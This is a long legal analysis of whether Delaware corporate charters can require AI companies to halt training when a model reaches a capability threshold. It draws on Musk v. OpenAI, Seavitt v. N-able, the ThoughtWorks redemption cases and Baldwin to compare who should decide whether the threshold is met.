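Two months later the companies changed the terms again. Under the agreement OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress." Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a revenue share. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products would still run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive.

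Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause was dead, and noted that The Verge had reached the same conclusion. The inference is reasonable. The announcement establishes that the payments no longer depend on capability, and it gives the license an end date. But it does not mention the expert panel or Microsoft's rights to research methods. Under the October terms, those rights could end early if the panel verified AGI, and that part of the clause may have survived.

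OpenAI described the new agreement as more predictable for both companies. They had replaced a capability trigger with dates and a cap, at least for the payments, which they could do because they were only dividing money. A charter meant to prevent harm from a dangerous model can't use a date instead, because nobody knows in advance when such a model will arrive.

### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was already AGI

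Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a California state court in San Francisco on February 29, 2024. He alleged that they had broken a "Founding Agreement" to develop AGI as a nonprofit, for the benefit of humanity, and to make the technology open. He also alleged that GPT-4 "is an AGI algorithm" and was therefore outside Microsoft's license. He asked the court to rule that this was so, and to rule the same for Q*, an unreleased OpenAI system known mainly from press reports, and for other models still in development.

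Musk's evidence was mostly exam results. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, in the 99th on the verbal section of a graduate admissions test, and 77 percent on a sommelier exam. He also quoted Microsoft's own researchers, who had written that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. This was probably his best evidence because it came from the licensee's staff, but OpenAI could have relied on the words "yet still incomplete".

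GPT-4's exam scores fit Musk's definition of AGI, a machine with intelligence for a wide variety of tasks, like a human's. They were much weaker evidence that it outperformed people at most economically valuable work. If The Information's report is right, the 2023 agreement already defined AGI by profit when Musk sued, and the scores would have had little bearing on the license. Musk may have been arguing about a test the contract didn't contain. A stockholder suing under a charter should be able to avoid this mistake because charters are public, unless the charter takes its definition from a confidential document.

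Musk had pleaded that the contract gave the decision to OpenAI's board, so he also had to explain why a judge should make the finding at all. He argued that the directors who joined after Altman's brief removal in November 2023 lacked expertise in AI and were "ill equipped by design" to decide independently. In the terms of the sample clause, he had described version B but was asking the judge to treat it like version A. Even a judge who agreed with him about the directors might have concluded only that their determination deserved no deference, or that honest directors had to make a new one.

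In its *Defendants' Application for Complex Designation* (2024), OpenAI denied that GPT-4 was AGI and that any Founding Agreement existed. It asked for a judge experienced in complicated cases, partly because it expected disputes about expert evidence. It also warned that Musk, as a competitor, would use the case to seek access to its technology. A company sued in Delaware could raise the same objection if the stockholder had ties to a rival AI company, and the judge might then let only outside experts examine the model. The court in Musk's case granted OpenAI's request for an experienced judge, according to Gazetteer SF's *Elon vs. OpenAI*. But Musk dropped the case a day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. The state court therefore never considered what GPT-4 could do.

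He sued again in August 2024, this time in a federal court in California. In the new complaint, excerpted in HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal*, he asked the court to declare that GPT-4, two of its successors and other next-generation models were AGI. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers put some claims on hold and sent others to an early trial, using OpenAI's proposal for which claims should go first. In her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, Gonzalez Rogers (2025) then ruled on that first group of claims, which did not include a request to declare a model AGI.

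The most likely explanation is that the request was one of the claims on hold. There appears to be no ruling that accepts or rejects it. In January 2026 the judge let claims of fraud, constructive fraud, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment against OpenAI proceed, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that only the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment remained by the eve of trial in April. Both depended on what OpenAI's founders had promised and what they had done with a charity's assets, so nobody had to prove what any model could do.

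Much of the litigation concerned whether OpenAI had made a binding promise at all. Musk relied partly on the nonprofit's 2015 certificate of incorporation, which commits it to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". OpenAI replied that the certificate contained no promise to Musk. In the 2025 order, Gonzalez Rogers held that his emails with the founders did not amount to an express contract, but that he could try to prove an implied one. She had also held that he lacked standing to sue on OpenAI's behalf.

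A stockholder suing under the sample clause would start from a stronger position than Musk did. Delaware judges treat a charter as a contract between a company and its stockholders, so the stockholder would not have to use old emails to prove a promise. OpenAI's nonprofit has no stock and no members under its 2015 certificate.

### The limits on Stuart Russell's testimony

Musk's only expert witness on AI technology was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has studied AI safety for many years. On April 30, 2026, the judge granted a request from OpenAI's lawyers to keep him from testifying about extinction and other catastrophes.

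NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) quotes much of the argument. Steve Molo, a lawyer for Musk, said the risks were scientifically accepted and it was ironic to keep them from the jury. Gonzalez Rogers answered that Russell "can testify to the risks I've found credible". She accepted that AI carries risks but said "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" and she would not let the issue sidetrack the case. She added that a federal court might hold such a trial one day.

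Her main reason was relevance, since whether AI might kill everyone has little to do with whether OpenAI's founders broke a promise about a charity. Her remark about credible risks suggests that she also considered how well supported each risk was, but in the reported exchange she did not find that Russell was unqualified or that his methods were unreliable.

A year earlier, Gonzalez Rogers had also refused to let a group of former OpenAI employees file an amicus brief, which is a submission from people who are not parties to a case. She refused because the brief contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal issues. People who know how a company tests its models may therefore have to testify and face cross-examination before a court will consider what they know.

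A Delaware judge could exclude general testimony about AI risk for the same reason. Under the sample clause, the chance of human extinction has no bearing on whether a particular model gives novices substantial help. Different wording could make such testimony relevant. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold mentions catastrophic damage, so a challenger relying on that definition would need some evidence about catastrophe. Because the Court of Chancery has no jury that alarming testimony could sway, a judge might also hear the testimony and give it little weight.

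Russell testified on May 4. According to eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026), he told the jury about cybersecurity threats, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend), and the pressure on companies that believe the first to reach AGI will win everything. He described a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety". His role did not include assessing OpenAI's internal safety policies or reviewing its corporate documents in detail. eWeek concluded that Musk's lawyers still had to connect Russell's concerns to specific decisions by OpenAI.

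A stockholder who called only a witness like Russell would have the same difficulty. Such a witness could explain why a company might be tempted to read its test results generously, which might help under version B. Under version A, the stockholder would need a witness who had tested the model or could analyze the company's tests.

### A verdict about timing

The trial lasted three weeks. On May 18, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims the same day, as AP reported in *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the filing deadline and did not decide the allegations, according to The Decoder (2026).

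Nobody disputed when Musk sued, but the date the time limit started to run was a question of fact. In her 2025 order, the judge declined to dismiss the fraud claim as late because she could not determine that date on the record she then had. After the trial, she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported that she suggested an appeal would be difficult because the issue was factual. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. It is unclear whether he has done so.

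The decision does not bind a Delaware judge or interpret a capability clause, but it shows that a court can hear three weeks of evidence about an AI company, including testimony from an AI expert, and dispose of the case without deciding a technical question. A Delaware judge could do the same if a stockholder sued too late. Delaware's usual limitations period for breach of contract is three years, which the Court of Chancery generally uses as a guide, but a dispute about a newly trained model would seldom be that old. The company might argue that an earlier model had already reached the Threshold and that the stockholder should have sued then, though to do so it would have to admit that it had been training in breach of its charter for years.

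## Charters that depend on outside findings: Seavitt v. N-able

OpenAI and Microsoft were writing a private contract, so they could choose almost any test for AGI and almost anyone to apply it. A charter must also comply with Delaware's corporation statute. A company that wanted to keep training could therefore challenge the clause in its own charter before any expert testified. It would argue that the clause has no effect because a charter cannot depend on an Evaluator's finding or on a safety framework kept in another document.

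### The wording of section 102(d)

Section 102(d) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* allows most charter provisions to depend on "facts ascertainable outside such instrument" if the charter sets out "clearly and explicitly" how those facts affect the provision. Facts include any event, such as a "determination or action by any person or body", including the company itself.

A few charter provisions cannot depend on outside facts, including the company's name, the number of its shares and any limit on directors' liability for damages. A clause about training is not one of them. It would fall under section 102(b)(1), which lets a charter regulate the business and limit the directors' powers in any way that Delaware law does not forbid.

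All three versions of the sample clause seem to fit the statute. A model gaining the ability to help novices is an event, a determination by the board is a determination by the corporation, and the Evaluator is a "person or body". Courts regularly ascertain disputed facts at trial, and the statute does not require the fact to be easy to find. Those points answer an objection a company might raise to version A, that nobody can "ascertain" an ability on which good experts disagree.

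### The N-able dispute

N-able, a software company, split off from its parent SolarWinds in July 2021. Before the split, the two private equity firms that controlled it, Silver Lake and Thoma Bravo, had it sign a stockholders' agreement. Under the agreement, N-able needed both firms' written consent to replace its chief executive, borrow more than $300 million, or do several other things that a board normally decides for itself. The firms would keep these consent rights until their combined holding fell below 30 percent.

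Section 141(a) puts the directors in charge of the company unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. The consent rights were in neither, but three clauses of N-able's charter, on board size, vacancies and the removal of directors, were "subject to" rights under the agreement. When stockholder Brian Seavitt sued in 2023, N-able argued that those two words had brought the agreement into the charter, and that section 102(d) allowed this.

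Vice Chancellor Laster (2024), in *Opinion Addressing the Validity of Provisions in a Stockholders Agreement*, rejected the argument. He wrote that no earlier case had addressed whether a charter could incorporate a private contract. He relied first on the difference between a fact and a provision, which is a clause in a legal document. Section 102(d) lets a charter take specific inputs from outside, but the rules that use them have to be in the charter. For example, another part of N-able's charter let the two firms fix the size of the board while they held at least 40 percent of the common stock, and Laster considered that valid. The rule was in the charter, and only the size of the holding had to come from elsewhere.

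He also gave policy reasons. Companies must file their charters with the state so that anyone can find out what a company may do and who controls it. N-able answered that stockholders could get agreements like this one through public filings or by demanding them. Laster replied that private companies need not file them, and that a stockholder would first have to suspect that an agreement existed and then keep asking for the latest version.

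The other reason was that the board must propose a charter amendment and the stockholders must then approve it. If the agreement were part of the charter, N-able and its favored investors could change the charter by amending the agreement, without a vote by the other stockholders. N-able and those investors had already amended the agreement once, five months after the split.

Laster compared a charter to a statute. A legislature cannot delegate lawmaking to private parties, but it can let an official or body find the facts to which the law applies. The comparison helps version C, in which the charter sets the standard and the Evaluator determines whether a model meets it.

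He concluded that the charter's references to the agreement were "nullities". The parties agreed on the facts, so he decided the case without a trial. A judge could decide a challenge to the sample clause in the same way, without hearing anything about biology.

### Section 122(18) and the later rulings

Delaware's legislature had already changed part of the law. Section 122(18), in force from August 1, 2024, lets a company, despite section 141(a), promise its stockholders by contract that it will not take certain actions, or will take them only with someone's consent. The section did not apply to N-able's case, which was already pending. In newer disputes, such a contract no longer needs to be made part of the charter.

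The new law did not change the rule about what a charter may incorporate by reference. *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds Charters Cannot Incorporate Private Agreements by Reference*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, treats that question as separate from the section 141(a) analysis that the new law displaced. Section 102(d) still has the wording that Laster quoted, and the changes described in Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) affect other sections.

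An AI company could now make its promise to stop training in a contract with a safety-minded investor. The contract could incorporate a safety framework and every later revision of it. But the company and the investor could cancel the contract without asking anyone else, and other stockholders usually could not enforce it.

Such a contract is unenforceable to the extent that it conflicts with the charter, or would be contrary to Delaware law if the charter contained it. A company trying to escape the contract might argue that its promise to follow a changing framework is unenforceable on the second ground, because Seavitt keeps references to such frameworks out of charters. But Seavitt is probably better read as limiting where a company may write its rules, and as having little to do with which rules it may adopt.

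In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Moelis, the decision that Seavitt had largely followed on section 141(a). The stockholder in Moelis had sued nearly ten years after the company signed the agreement. The court held that this was too late and did not decide whether the agreement's terms were valid, as Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis* (2026) explains. The delay could defeat the challenge because the court considered the terms voidable, meaning they stood until someone successfully challenged them, rather than void, meaning they never had any effect. They were voidable rather than void because the company could lawfully have put them in its charter, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026). In May the court reversed a similar decision, Wagner, for the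 same reasons, according to Ervine's *Stockholders Agreement Challenge Ends Like Moelis* (2026).

Neither ruling appears to have dealt with section 102(d). In June, Laster's *Opinion Approving Settlement* (2026) noted the reversals in Moelis and Wagner but listed none for Seavitt. Seavitt's treatment of the consent rights as void is now doubtful, but its reading of section 102(d) seems to stand.

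Laster also read Moelis as implicitly rejecting the idea that a charter cannot alter some core of the board's power. That reading supports a clause that takes the decision to continue training away from the directors. The Moelis plaintiff had argued that whoever receives a board power under a charter must also take on the directors' fiduciary duties, and Laster noted that the Supreme Court did not adopt this argument. This matters for version C because few testing bodies would agree to be the Evaluator if they could be sued as directors are. These are one judge's inferences, though, in a case where both sides wanted the settlement approved.

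A badly drafted clause may also survive under Moelis. A company that wrongly referred to an outside framework could have copied the framework into its charter instead, so a court might now hold the reference voidable rather than void. If the company had advertised the clause to investors for years and challenged it only when a model came close to the Threshold, it could lose because it had waited too long.

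### Naming an Evaluator

No Delaware ruling appears to cover a charter that names an AI evaluator or incorporates a safety framework, so the answers from here on are inferences from the statute and Seavitt.

Version C is probably valid. Laster discussed an earlier case about the dating company Bumble, whose charter gave ten votes to each share held by a "Principal Stockholder", meaning a party to a particular outside contract. Whether a stockholder was a party to that contract was an outside fact, and the charter stated how that fact affected voting power. Version C likewise relies on one outside fact, the Evaluator's determination, and the charter states the consequence.

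The company's best argument would be about the word "substantial". Laster quoted a dictionary that distinguishes a fact from its "legal effect, consequence, or interpretation". An Evaluator that decides how much help counts as substantial is interpreting the charter as well as testing the model. If the Evaluator published its own definition and revised it every year, the company could say that the real rule was in that document.

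The stockholder could answer that section 102(d) has its own, wider definition of facts, which includes determinations. The history of the merger statute helps the stockholder. After a Delaware judge held that directors could not leave the final price of a merger to a third party, the legislature amended that statute to let the price depend on outside facts, including a person's determination. Valuing a company takes judgment, so the legislature evidently did not limit "facts" to things anyone can look up.

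The stockholder would probably win. A drafter could make the clause safer by defining "substantial" in the charter and asking the Evaluator only whether a model meets that definition. The definition could be, for example, at least doubling the share of novices who complete a specified exercise. Section 115, which protects access to Delaware's courts, also bears on the separate question of how far the finding would bind a judge.

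### A safety framework "as amended from time to time"

AI companies already define dangerous capabilities in their safety policies, so a drafter might be tempted to write:

> The Corporation shall suspend training of any model that reaches the biological threshold in its safety framework, as amended from time to time.

Either side might attack this wording. A company about to reach the threshold would want the court to strike out the whole clause. If the company had just raised the threshold to avoid stopping, a stockholder would want the court to strike out only the last six words.

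The argument against the wording, drawn from Seavitt, is that the rule is in another document and the company can rewrite it without a stockholder vote. N-able at least needed an investor's agreement to change its contract. Anthropic needed no stockholder's consent to reword its CB-2 threshold, and under a clause like this one, the new wording would have changed what the charter required.

Section 102(d) supports the wording because it covers an "action" by the corporation, and adopting a new framework is an action. The wording also has support from Bicoastal, a 1991 Delaware Supreme Court decision that upheld a term barring a company from redeeming certain preferred shares if doing so would violate a covenant in any of its contracts. The company could change the effect of that term by signing a new contract. Laster accepted that Bicoastal supported N-able more strongly than Bumble did, but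 he explained that the term in Bicoastal depended on a yes-or-no fact, whether there was a breach. Whether a model is above the framework's threshold is also a yes-or-no question.

The analogy is imperfect because the charter in Bicoastal defined its own rule and took only a result from the contracts, whereas here the framework would define the charter's central term. A company can also loosen its own framework alone, while loosening a contract usually requires the other party's consent. A judge would probably refuse to let later amendments to the framework change the duty to stop.

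It is harder to predict what would be left of the clause without the reference. N-able's clauses on board size and vacancies still worked because they contained rules of their own, but this clause would have no threshold. The judge might use the framework in force when the stockholders approved the charter, or might find nothing definite enough to enforce. A drafter can avoid the problem by copying the definition into the charter, though every later improvement would then need a stockholder vote. Referring to one dated version would prevent the definition from changing without a charter amendment, but readers would still have to find the rule elsewhere.

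### A benchmark that its author revises

Now suppose the charter requires a stop when a model scores above 0.57 on a named benchmark, and the benchmark's author later replaces a third of the questions. A score is more clearly a fact than an Evaluator's judgment is, but here someone outside the company has changed what the score means.

Laster considered a similar problem in a case called AIM, where a company's bylaws took their definition of "affiliate" from federal securities law. He conceded that this technically borrowed a standard that could change, but nobody had challenged it, and the parties could not revise a government regulation at will. The company could argue that this reasoning applies only to governments and that a benchmark's author is a private party. The stockholder could reply that the danger in Seavitt was insiders rewriting the charter, and that an independent author is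 not an insider. The stockholder could also point out that preferred stock can pay a dividend tied to a published interest rate, even though the publisher may change how it calculates the rate. The stockholder has the better argument unless the company funds or controls the author.

A charter that did not specify which version counts would be more likely to fail the requirement to be clear and explicit. Anthropic's update to its scoring software would have moved two models to opposite sides of a 0.57 cut-off. A judge would probably choose a version rather than discard the clause. The court's concern for the stockholders' vote in Seavitt favors the version they approved, even if it has since become outdated, as a standard did in Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis. A judge could instead choose the current version because the author may have corrected mistakes and nobody may be able to run the old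 one any more.

### An Evaluator that closes or refuses to act

The Evaluator might run out of money, or decline to test a model for fear of a lawsuit. The company would then say that it may keep training because there has been no determination under version C.

The stockholder would ask the judge to hear the evidence and decide, as under version A. Courts sometimes supply a substitute when the parties' chosen method has failed and the choice of method was incidental to their bargain. The company would reply that the choice of Evaluator was central, because the stockholders had approved a specialist and had not voted for a judge to decide instead.

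The company would probably win, unless it had kept the Evaluator from making a determination. Contract law generally does not let a party benefit from the absence of an event that it prevented. If the company had withheld the model or stopped paying the Evaluator, the judge could excuse the missing determination and decide the question on the evidence.

The result reverses if the charter requires training to stop "unless the Evaluator has ruled out" that the model has reached the Threshold. The company would then have to stop training when the Evaluator closed, even if the model were harmless, and might need a charter amendment to resume. The company would therefore have a strong reason to keep the Evaluator in business.

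A drafter could instead have the president of a named scientific academy appoint a replacement if the Evaluator does not report within 60 days. Section 102(d) would cover the appointment as an action by a person outside the company. It would also cover an appointment by the board, but the directors could then choose the most lenient tester available.

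## Conditions the board decides: the ThoughtWorks case

If a charter does not name an outsider to find a fact, the directors will usually decide it first. The closest Delaware case in which a stockholder disputed the directors' decision involved ThoughtWorks, a software consulting firm whose charter required it to buy back certain shares if it had the funds. The directors repeatedly concluded that it had very little, the investors said it had plenty, and the Court of Chancery sided with the directors.

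### Sixteen quarters of review

In April 2000, just after the peak of the dot-com boom, funds advised by SV Investment Partners paid $26.6 million for preferred stock in ThoughtWorks. Both sides expected the company to go public within a year or two. If it had not done so after five years, the charter let the investors require it to redeem (buy back) their shares "for cash out of any funds legally available therefor". The boom ended, the company stayed private, and unpaid dividends of 9 percent a year raised the redemption price.

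In August 2006 the funds demanded $45 million. The directors consulted a law firm and AlixPartners, a financial adviser. The lawyers told them to stay within the company's surplus (roughly, its assets minus its debts and the par value of its stock) and to lower the figure if paying it would threaten the company's survival. The board found $500,000 available and redeemed shares for that amount. It repeated this process in each of the next sixteen quarters, and by 2010 it had redeemed a total of $4.1 million of stock. The funds refused to hand in their share certificates for payment.

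In March 2010 AlixPartners put the company's net assets at $6.2 million to $22.3 million and the cash available for redemptions at about $1 million to $3 million. The board, which had just learned that a significant customer was falling behind on its payments and that the company was waiting longer to collect its bills, declared a redemption of "$0.00".

The company also tried to borrow the money. AlixPartners contacted seventy possible lenders, and the best offer would have left about $23 million for redemptions, on condition that the holders gave up all of their preferred stock. The funds declined. By April 2010 the full redemption price had reached about $66.9 million.

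At trial the funds relied on one expert, Laura Stamm, who valued the company's equity at $68 million to $137 million. She used projected cash flows and comparisons with similar companies and deals. The funds argued that this value was surplus, that "funds legally available" simply meant surplus, and that the company therefore had to pay in full.

### The test for overturning the board's figure

In *SV Investment Partners, LLC v. ThoughtWorks, Inc.* (2010), Vice Chancellor Laster, who later decided *Seavitt*, ruled for the company. He first worked out the meaning of "funds legally available" from dictionaries and earlier cases, without deferring to anyone. "Funds" are cash, or something a company can readily turn into cash, while surplus is only a figure on a balance sheet. Funds are "legally available" if the company can spend them without breaking the law or becoming insolvent.

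On the amount, he did defer. When directors have deliberated over a question that takes so much judgment, he wrote, a dispute about it does not turn into a "mini-appraisal" by the court. The challenger has to prove that the board acted in bad faith, that it relied on unreliable methods and data, or that its answer was so far off the mark as to constitute actual or constructive fraud. (Constructive fraud is conduct that the law treats as fraud without proof of an intention to deceive.)

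The funds had not tried to prove any of this. On their lawyers' instructions, Stamm had treated the company's value as the amount of funds legally available. She had not considered how much the company could pay and still stay in business, how a payment of tens of millions would affect the projections she was using, or where the cash would come from. Laster called her opinion "defensible as a theoretical exercise". He gave more weight to the $23 million offer, because it showed what somebody was actually willing to lend.

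A stockholder's expert on AI could fail in the same way. A model's high score on a virology exam doesn't prove that it gives novices substantial help, just as a high valuation doesn't prove that a company has cash. Even an expert who reran every test and concluded that the model had reached the Threshold would not have addressed the board's methods. Under Laster's test, the stockholder would also need evidence that the board's tests could not have detected the ability. For example, the testers might have spent only two days on elicitation, or used a version of the model that refused most of the questions.

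ThoughtWorks' charter also required it to value its assets "at the highest amount permissible under applicable law". Laster held that this neither removed the need for judgment nor obliged the court to accept the highest number an expert could offer "while keeping a straight face". A drafter might similarly tell an AI company's board to assume that a model has the greatest ability the evidence supports. Under Laster's approach, a judge could still defer to the board about what the evidence supports.

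### Klang and the 2011 appeal

Laster took his test from *Klang v. Smith's Food & Drug Centers* (Veasey, 1997), a Delaware Supreme Court decision about a supermarket chain that bought back half its shares. Section 160 of the corporation statute forbids a buyback that costs more than the company's surplus. The chain's balance sheet showed that the buyback and a related merger would leave a deficit of more than $100 million, but its board had an investment firm's opinion that the equity would be worth about $346 million at current values. The court held that a board may revalue the company's assets instead of relying on the balance sheet. It deferred to the board's valuation because the stockholder who sued had shown no bad faith, unreliable methods or fraud.

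Another passage in Klang would help a stockholder. The board's resolution gave the company's total liabilities as $1.46 billion, which was only its long-term debt. Veasey called this "sloppy work" but held that it made no difference, because the statute requires that a surplus exist, not that the board record one. He wrote that Section 160 covers transactions "that directors have no authority to execute". Version A of the sample clause works the same way. If a model has reached the Threshold, the duty to stop applies even if the board has resolved that it has not. But the court in Klang accepted the board's own measurement when deciding whether the surplus existed.

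The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the ThoughtWorks ruling on a narrower ground. In *SV Investment Partners, LLC v. ThoughtWorks, Inc.* (2011), Justice Ridgely did not decide whether "funds legally available" meant surplus, holding that the investment funds had failed to prove their case even if it did. He added that an appeal court will overturn a finding based on expert opinion only if the finding is arbitrary or has no evidence to support it.

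Ridgely repeated the three-part test, but he also wrote that the funds had to show that "more likely than not" the company had enough surplus. Those burdens can lead to different results. If a judge thinks it 60 percent likely that a model has reached the Threshold, but the board concluded otherwise honestly and with decent tests, the stockholder has met the "more likely than not" burden and failed the three-part test. The funds had met neither, so Ridgely did not need to reconcile the two. He also did not decide whether a board loses deference if it acted on wrong legal advice about what its charter means, as the funds said ThoughtWorks' board had.

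### The wording the board could not settle

The funds had won an earlier lawsuit over redemption. On July 1, 2005, ThoughtWorks' directors heard that the company had about $1.3 million in cash and about $1.4 million in payroll and credit card bills coming due. The charter excluded from redemption any money "designated by the Board of Directors" as necessary for working capital in "the fiscal year of the Redemption Date". The board decided that the company needed more working capital than it had in cash, and refused to redeem anything. The company then brought the lawsuit, asking the Court of Chancery to declare that it could set money aside like this every year.

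In *ThoughtWorks, Inc. v. SV Investment Partners, LLC* (2006), Vice Chancellor Lamb ruled against the company. He read the words himself and concluded that they covered fiscal 2005 only, without asking whether the directors' reading was reasonable or held in good faith. The drafting history supported his conclusion, since ThoughtWorks had proposed an exclusion with no time limit and the funds had replied with the narrower wording.

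The two limits on redemption are in the same sentence of the charter. One has the board designate working capital, much like version B. The other refers to "funds legally available" without specifying who decides, much like version A. Laster deferred to the directors on this second limit in 2010. This is the company's best point under version A, because the court deferred to a board that the charter had not named as the decision-maker for that limit. The stockholder could answer that Laster did not discuss whether the difference in wording mattered.

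Lamb also rejected an attempt to avoid the charter by relabeling. Preferred stockholders had to approve the annual budget and any contract outside it worth $500,000 or more a year. After a disagreement in 2002, ThoughtWorks stopped submitting budgets and prepared "operating plans" instead. It then argued that a $10 million line of credit needed no consent because the plans included lines of credit. Lamb held that this would let the company escape both approvals. A court would probably also reject an AI company's attempt to avoid its charter by renaming a training run "post-deployment research."

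### The business judgment argument and the reply

An AI company would first cite section 141(a) of the Delaware Code and argue that deciding which expert to believe about a model is part of running the business. In DSM Holdco v. Demoulas, a 2026 Delaware opinion, three directors had suspended and then dismissed a chief executive who had proved to be a good operator. The business judgment rule protected them because they had acted in good faith and "rationally concluded" that his resistance to oversight threatened the company.

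But section 141(a) is subject to the charter, and directors have no discretion to breach a clause that requires training to stop. The Delaware Court of Chancery's decision in *Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority v. Volgenau* (2012) supports this. A stockholder alleged that directors had caused their company to violate a charter provision on equal payment for shares in a merger. According to the law firm Morris James, the court held that such a violation can support a claim against the directors for breach of fiduciary duty. If the charter had not addressed the issue, the directors would have had discretion over how to divide the payment. The court ruled before trial, so it established only that the claim could go ahead.

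This reply establishes that directors may not train a model that has reached the Threshold, but it doesn't settle who determines whether a model has reached it. A stockholder must also persuade the judge that a court, not the board, finds the facts on which a mandatory term depends. Klang makes that harder, because section 160 is also mandatory and the court still deferred to the directors' measurement.

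Under section 141(e), directors are also "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on reports from the company's own officers and employees, or from outsiders whom they reasonably believe to be expert and whom the company chose with reasonable care. Directors who let training continue because of a competent but mistaken report would therefore have a good defense to a claim against them personally. But the report would not change what the model can do, so section 141(e) would not be a defense if a stockholder sued the company under version A for a declaration that the model had reached the Threshold.

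It also protects directors only when they rely on a report, so it would not cover a board that overruled its testers' report that a model had reached the Threshold. ThoughtWorks' directors also departed from their adviser's figures, but they had new information about the company's customers and chose the option that kept more cash in the company. An AI company's board that overruled a warning would be choosing the more dangerous option. The protection may also fail if directors sought a report to justify a decision they had already made.

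### Baldwin and the meaning of good faith

Version B lets the board determine "in good faith" whether the condition is met. The most useful case on such wording involves Richard Baldwin, who ran a mill for New Wood Resources, a limited liability company. After he left in 2016, the two sides sued each other. New Wood's operating agreement required it to cover his legal costs only if he had acted in good faith. The agreement let the managers, independent lawyers or the holders of a majority of the company's units decide whether he had. The majority holder's president, whom Baldwin's side had sued, signed a document finding that Baldwin had not. The document gave no reasons, and New Wood demanded about $542,000 back.

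In *Baldwin v. New Wood Resources LLC* (2022), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the decision about Baldwin had itself to be made in good faith, although the agreement did not say so. The court relied on a general rule that a party with discretion to decide whether a condition has occurred must do so in good faith. It sent the case back to the Superior Court, where Baldwin lost. In *New Wood Resources LLC v. Baldwin* (2023), Judge Rennie explained that the law presumes good faith and that Baldwin had to show an improper purpose. Even if the majority holder had considered the wrong facts and was "just plain wrong", that was not bad faith. When New Wood's lawyer asked him, Baldwin had said he had no basis for doubting the president's good faith.

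Rennie also held that the court could not decide for itself whether Baldwin had acted in good faith, because the agreement listed the decision-makers and did not include a court. Delaware's statute on the same subject lets a court order a different result, but the drafters had left that part out of the agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed for Rennie's reasons in a short order, *Baldwin v. New Wood Resources LLC* (2024).

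Under ThoughtWorks, unreliable methods and data are enough to defeat the board's finding, but under Baldwin they matter only if they reveal an improper purpose. A stockholder might therefore be better off if the clause did not mention the board's good faith, even though such language looks like a safeguard.

The company could not rely entirely on Baldwin, because a limited liability company's agreement can remove its managers' fiduciary duties, whereas a corporation's directors keep their duty of loyalty whatever the charter says. Totta v. CCSB Financial, a 2022 Delaware opinion, concerned a charter that limited large stockholders' votes. The charter let the board determine which stockholders to count together, and gave special force to determinations made "in good faith" on the information reasonably available. The board lost anyway, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed in 2023, because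 a charter cannot use such language to weaken a court's review of directors' loyalty. That board had interfered with an election, which Delaware judges examine more strictly than most decisions. Still, a stockholder could cite the case to argue that version B requires more of directors than honesty about the biology.

### Whether the test suits a safety trigger

Laster's reasons for deferring to the board in ThoughtWorks largely concerned creditors. For more than a century, courts have refused to make companies redeem stock when paying would leave them insolvent. Investors know this, and those who want more protection can lend money instead, or bargain for the right to take control of the board if the company fails to pay. If ThoughtWorks' directors were too cautious one quarter, the creditors were safer and the company still had to redeem the shares when it could. Capability thresholds have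 no such history, and if an AI company's board wrongly concludes that a model is below the Threshold, people outside the company bear the risk and the harm may be impossible to undo.

The stockholder would add that a safety clause exists to restrain the board. Deferring to the board on whether the clause applies would defeat much of that purpose, particularly when stopping would cost the company money.

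That argument is stronger against ThoughtWorks than against Klang. In Klang, Veasey said section 160 was meant to prevent boards from draining their companies at the expense of creditors, so the statute also restrained the board. The directors concluded that it allowed what they wanted to do, and the court deferred to them. A board can still receive deference when it has an interest in the outcome. Lamb found in 2006 that ThoughtWorks was desperate to avoid a sale or a heavy dilution of its existing owners, yet Laster praised its directors' good faith four years later.

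There are two better ways to distinguish Klang. Directors who approve an unlawful buyback may have to repay the money themselves, so they have a reason to be careful. The sample clause gives them no such reason. Outsiders can also check a valuation against what lenders will lend and buyers will pay. The only comparable check on a model's abilities is testing by outsiders, and the company controls their access to the model.

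Judges defer to directors on valuation partly because competent people disagree about it and directors know the company. Competent people also disagree about dangerous capabilities, as the reports on Anthropic's models show. A judge with no background in biology might welcome the business judgment argument as a reason not to choose between experts.

### Versions A and B under each approach

Under version A, a judge would probably decide what "substantial help" means without deferring to the board, as both Lamb and Laster did when interpreting ThoughtWorks' charter. It is harder to predict whether the judge would defer to the board on whether the model gives that help. The better view is that the judge should decide this independently and treat a careful board's conclusion as one piece of evidence, because the clause makes the duty depend on the model and is meant to bind the directors. But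 the judge might well defer, because ThoughtWorks is the closest precedent and the Supreme Court has repeated its test.

Version B points clearly to the board. The table shows who would win in three situations if the judge applied each approach strictly.

| What the judge finds | Version A, decided afresh | Version A, ThoughtWorks test | Version B, Baldwin test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The board was honest and its tests were sound, but the model has probably reached the Threshold | Stockholder | Company | Company |
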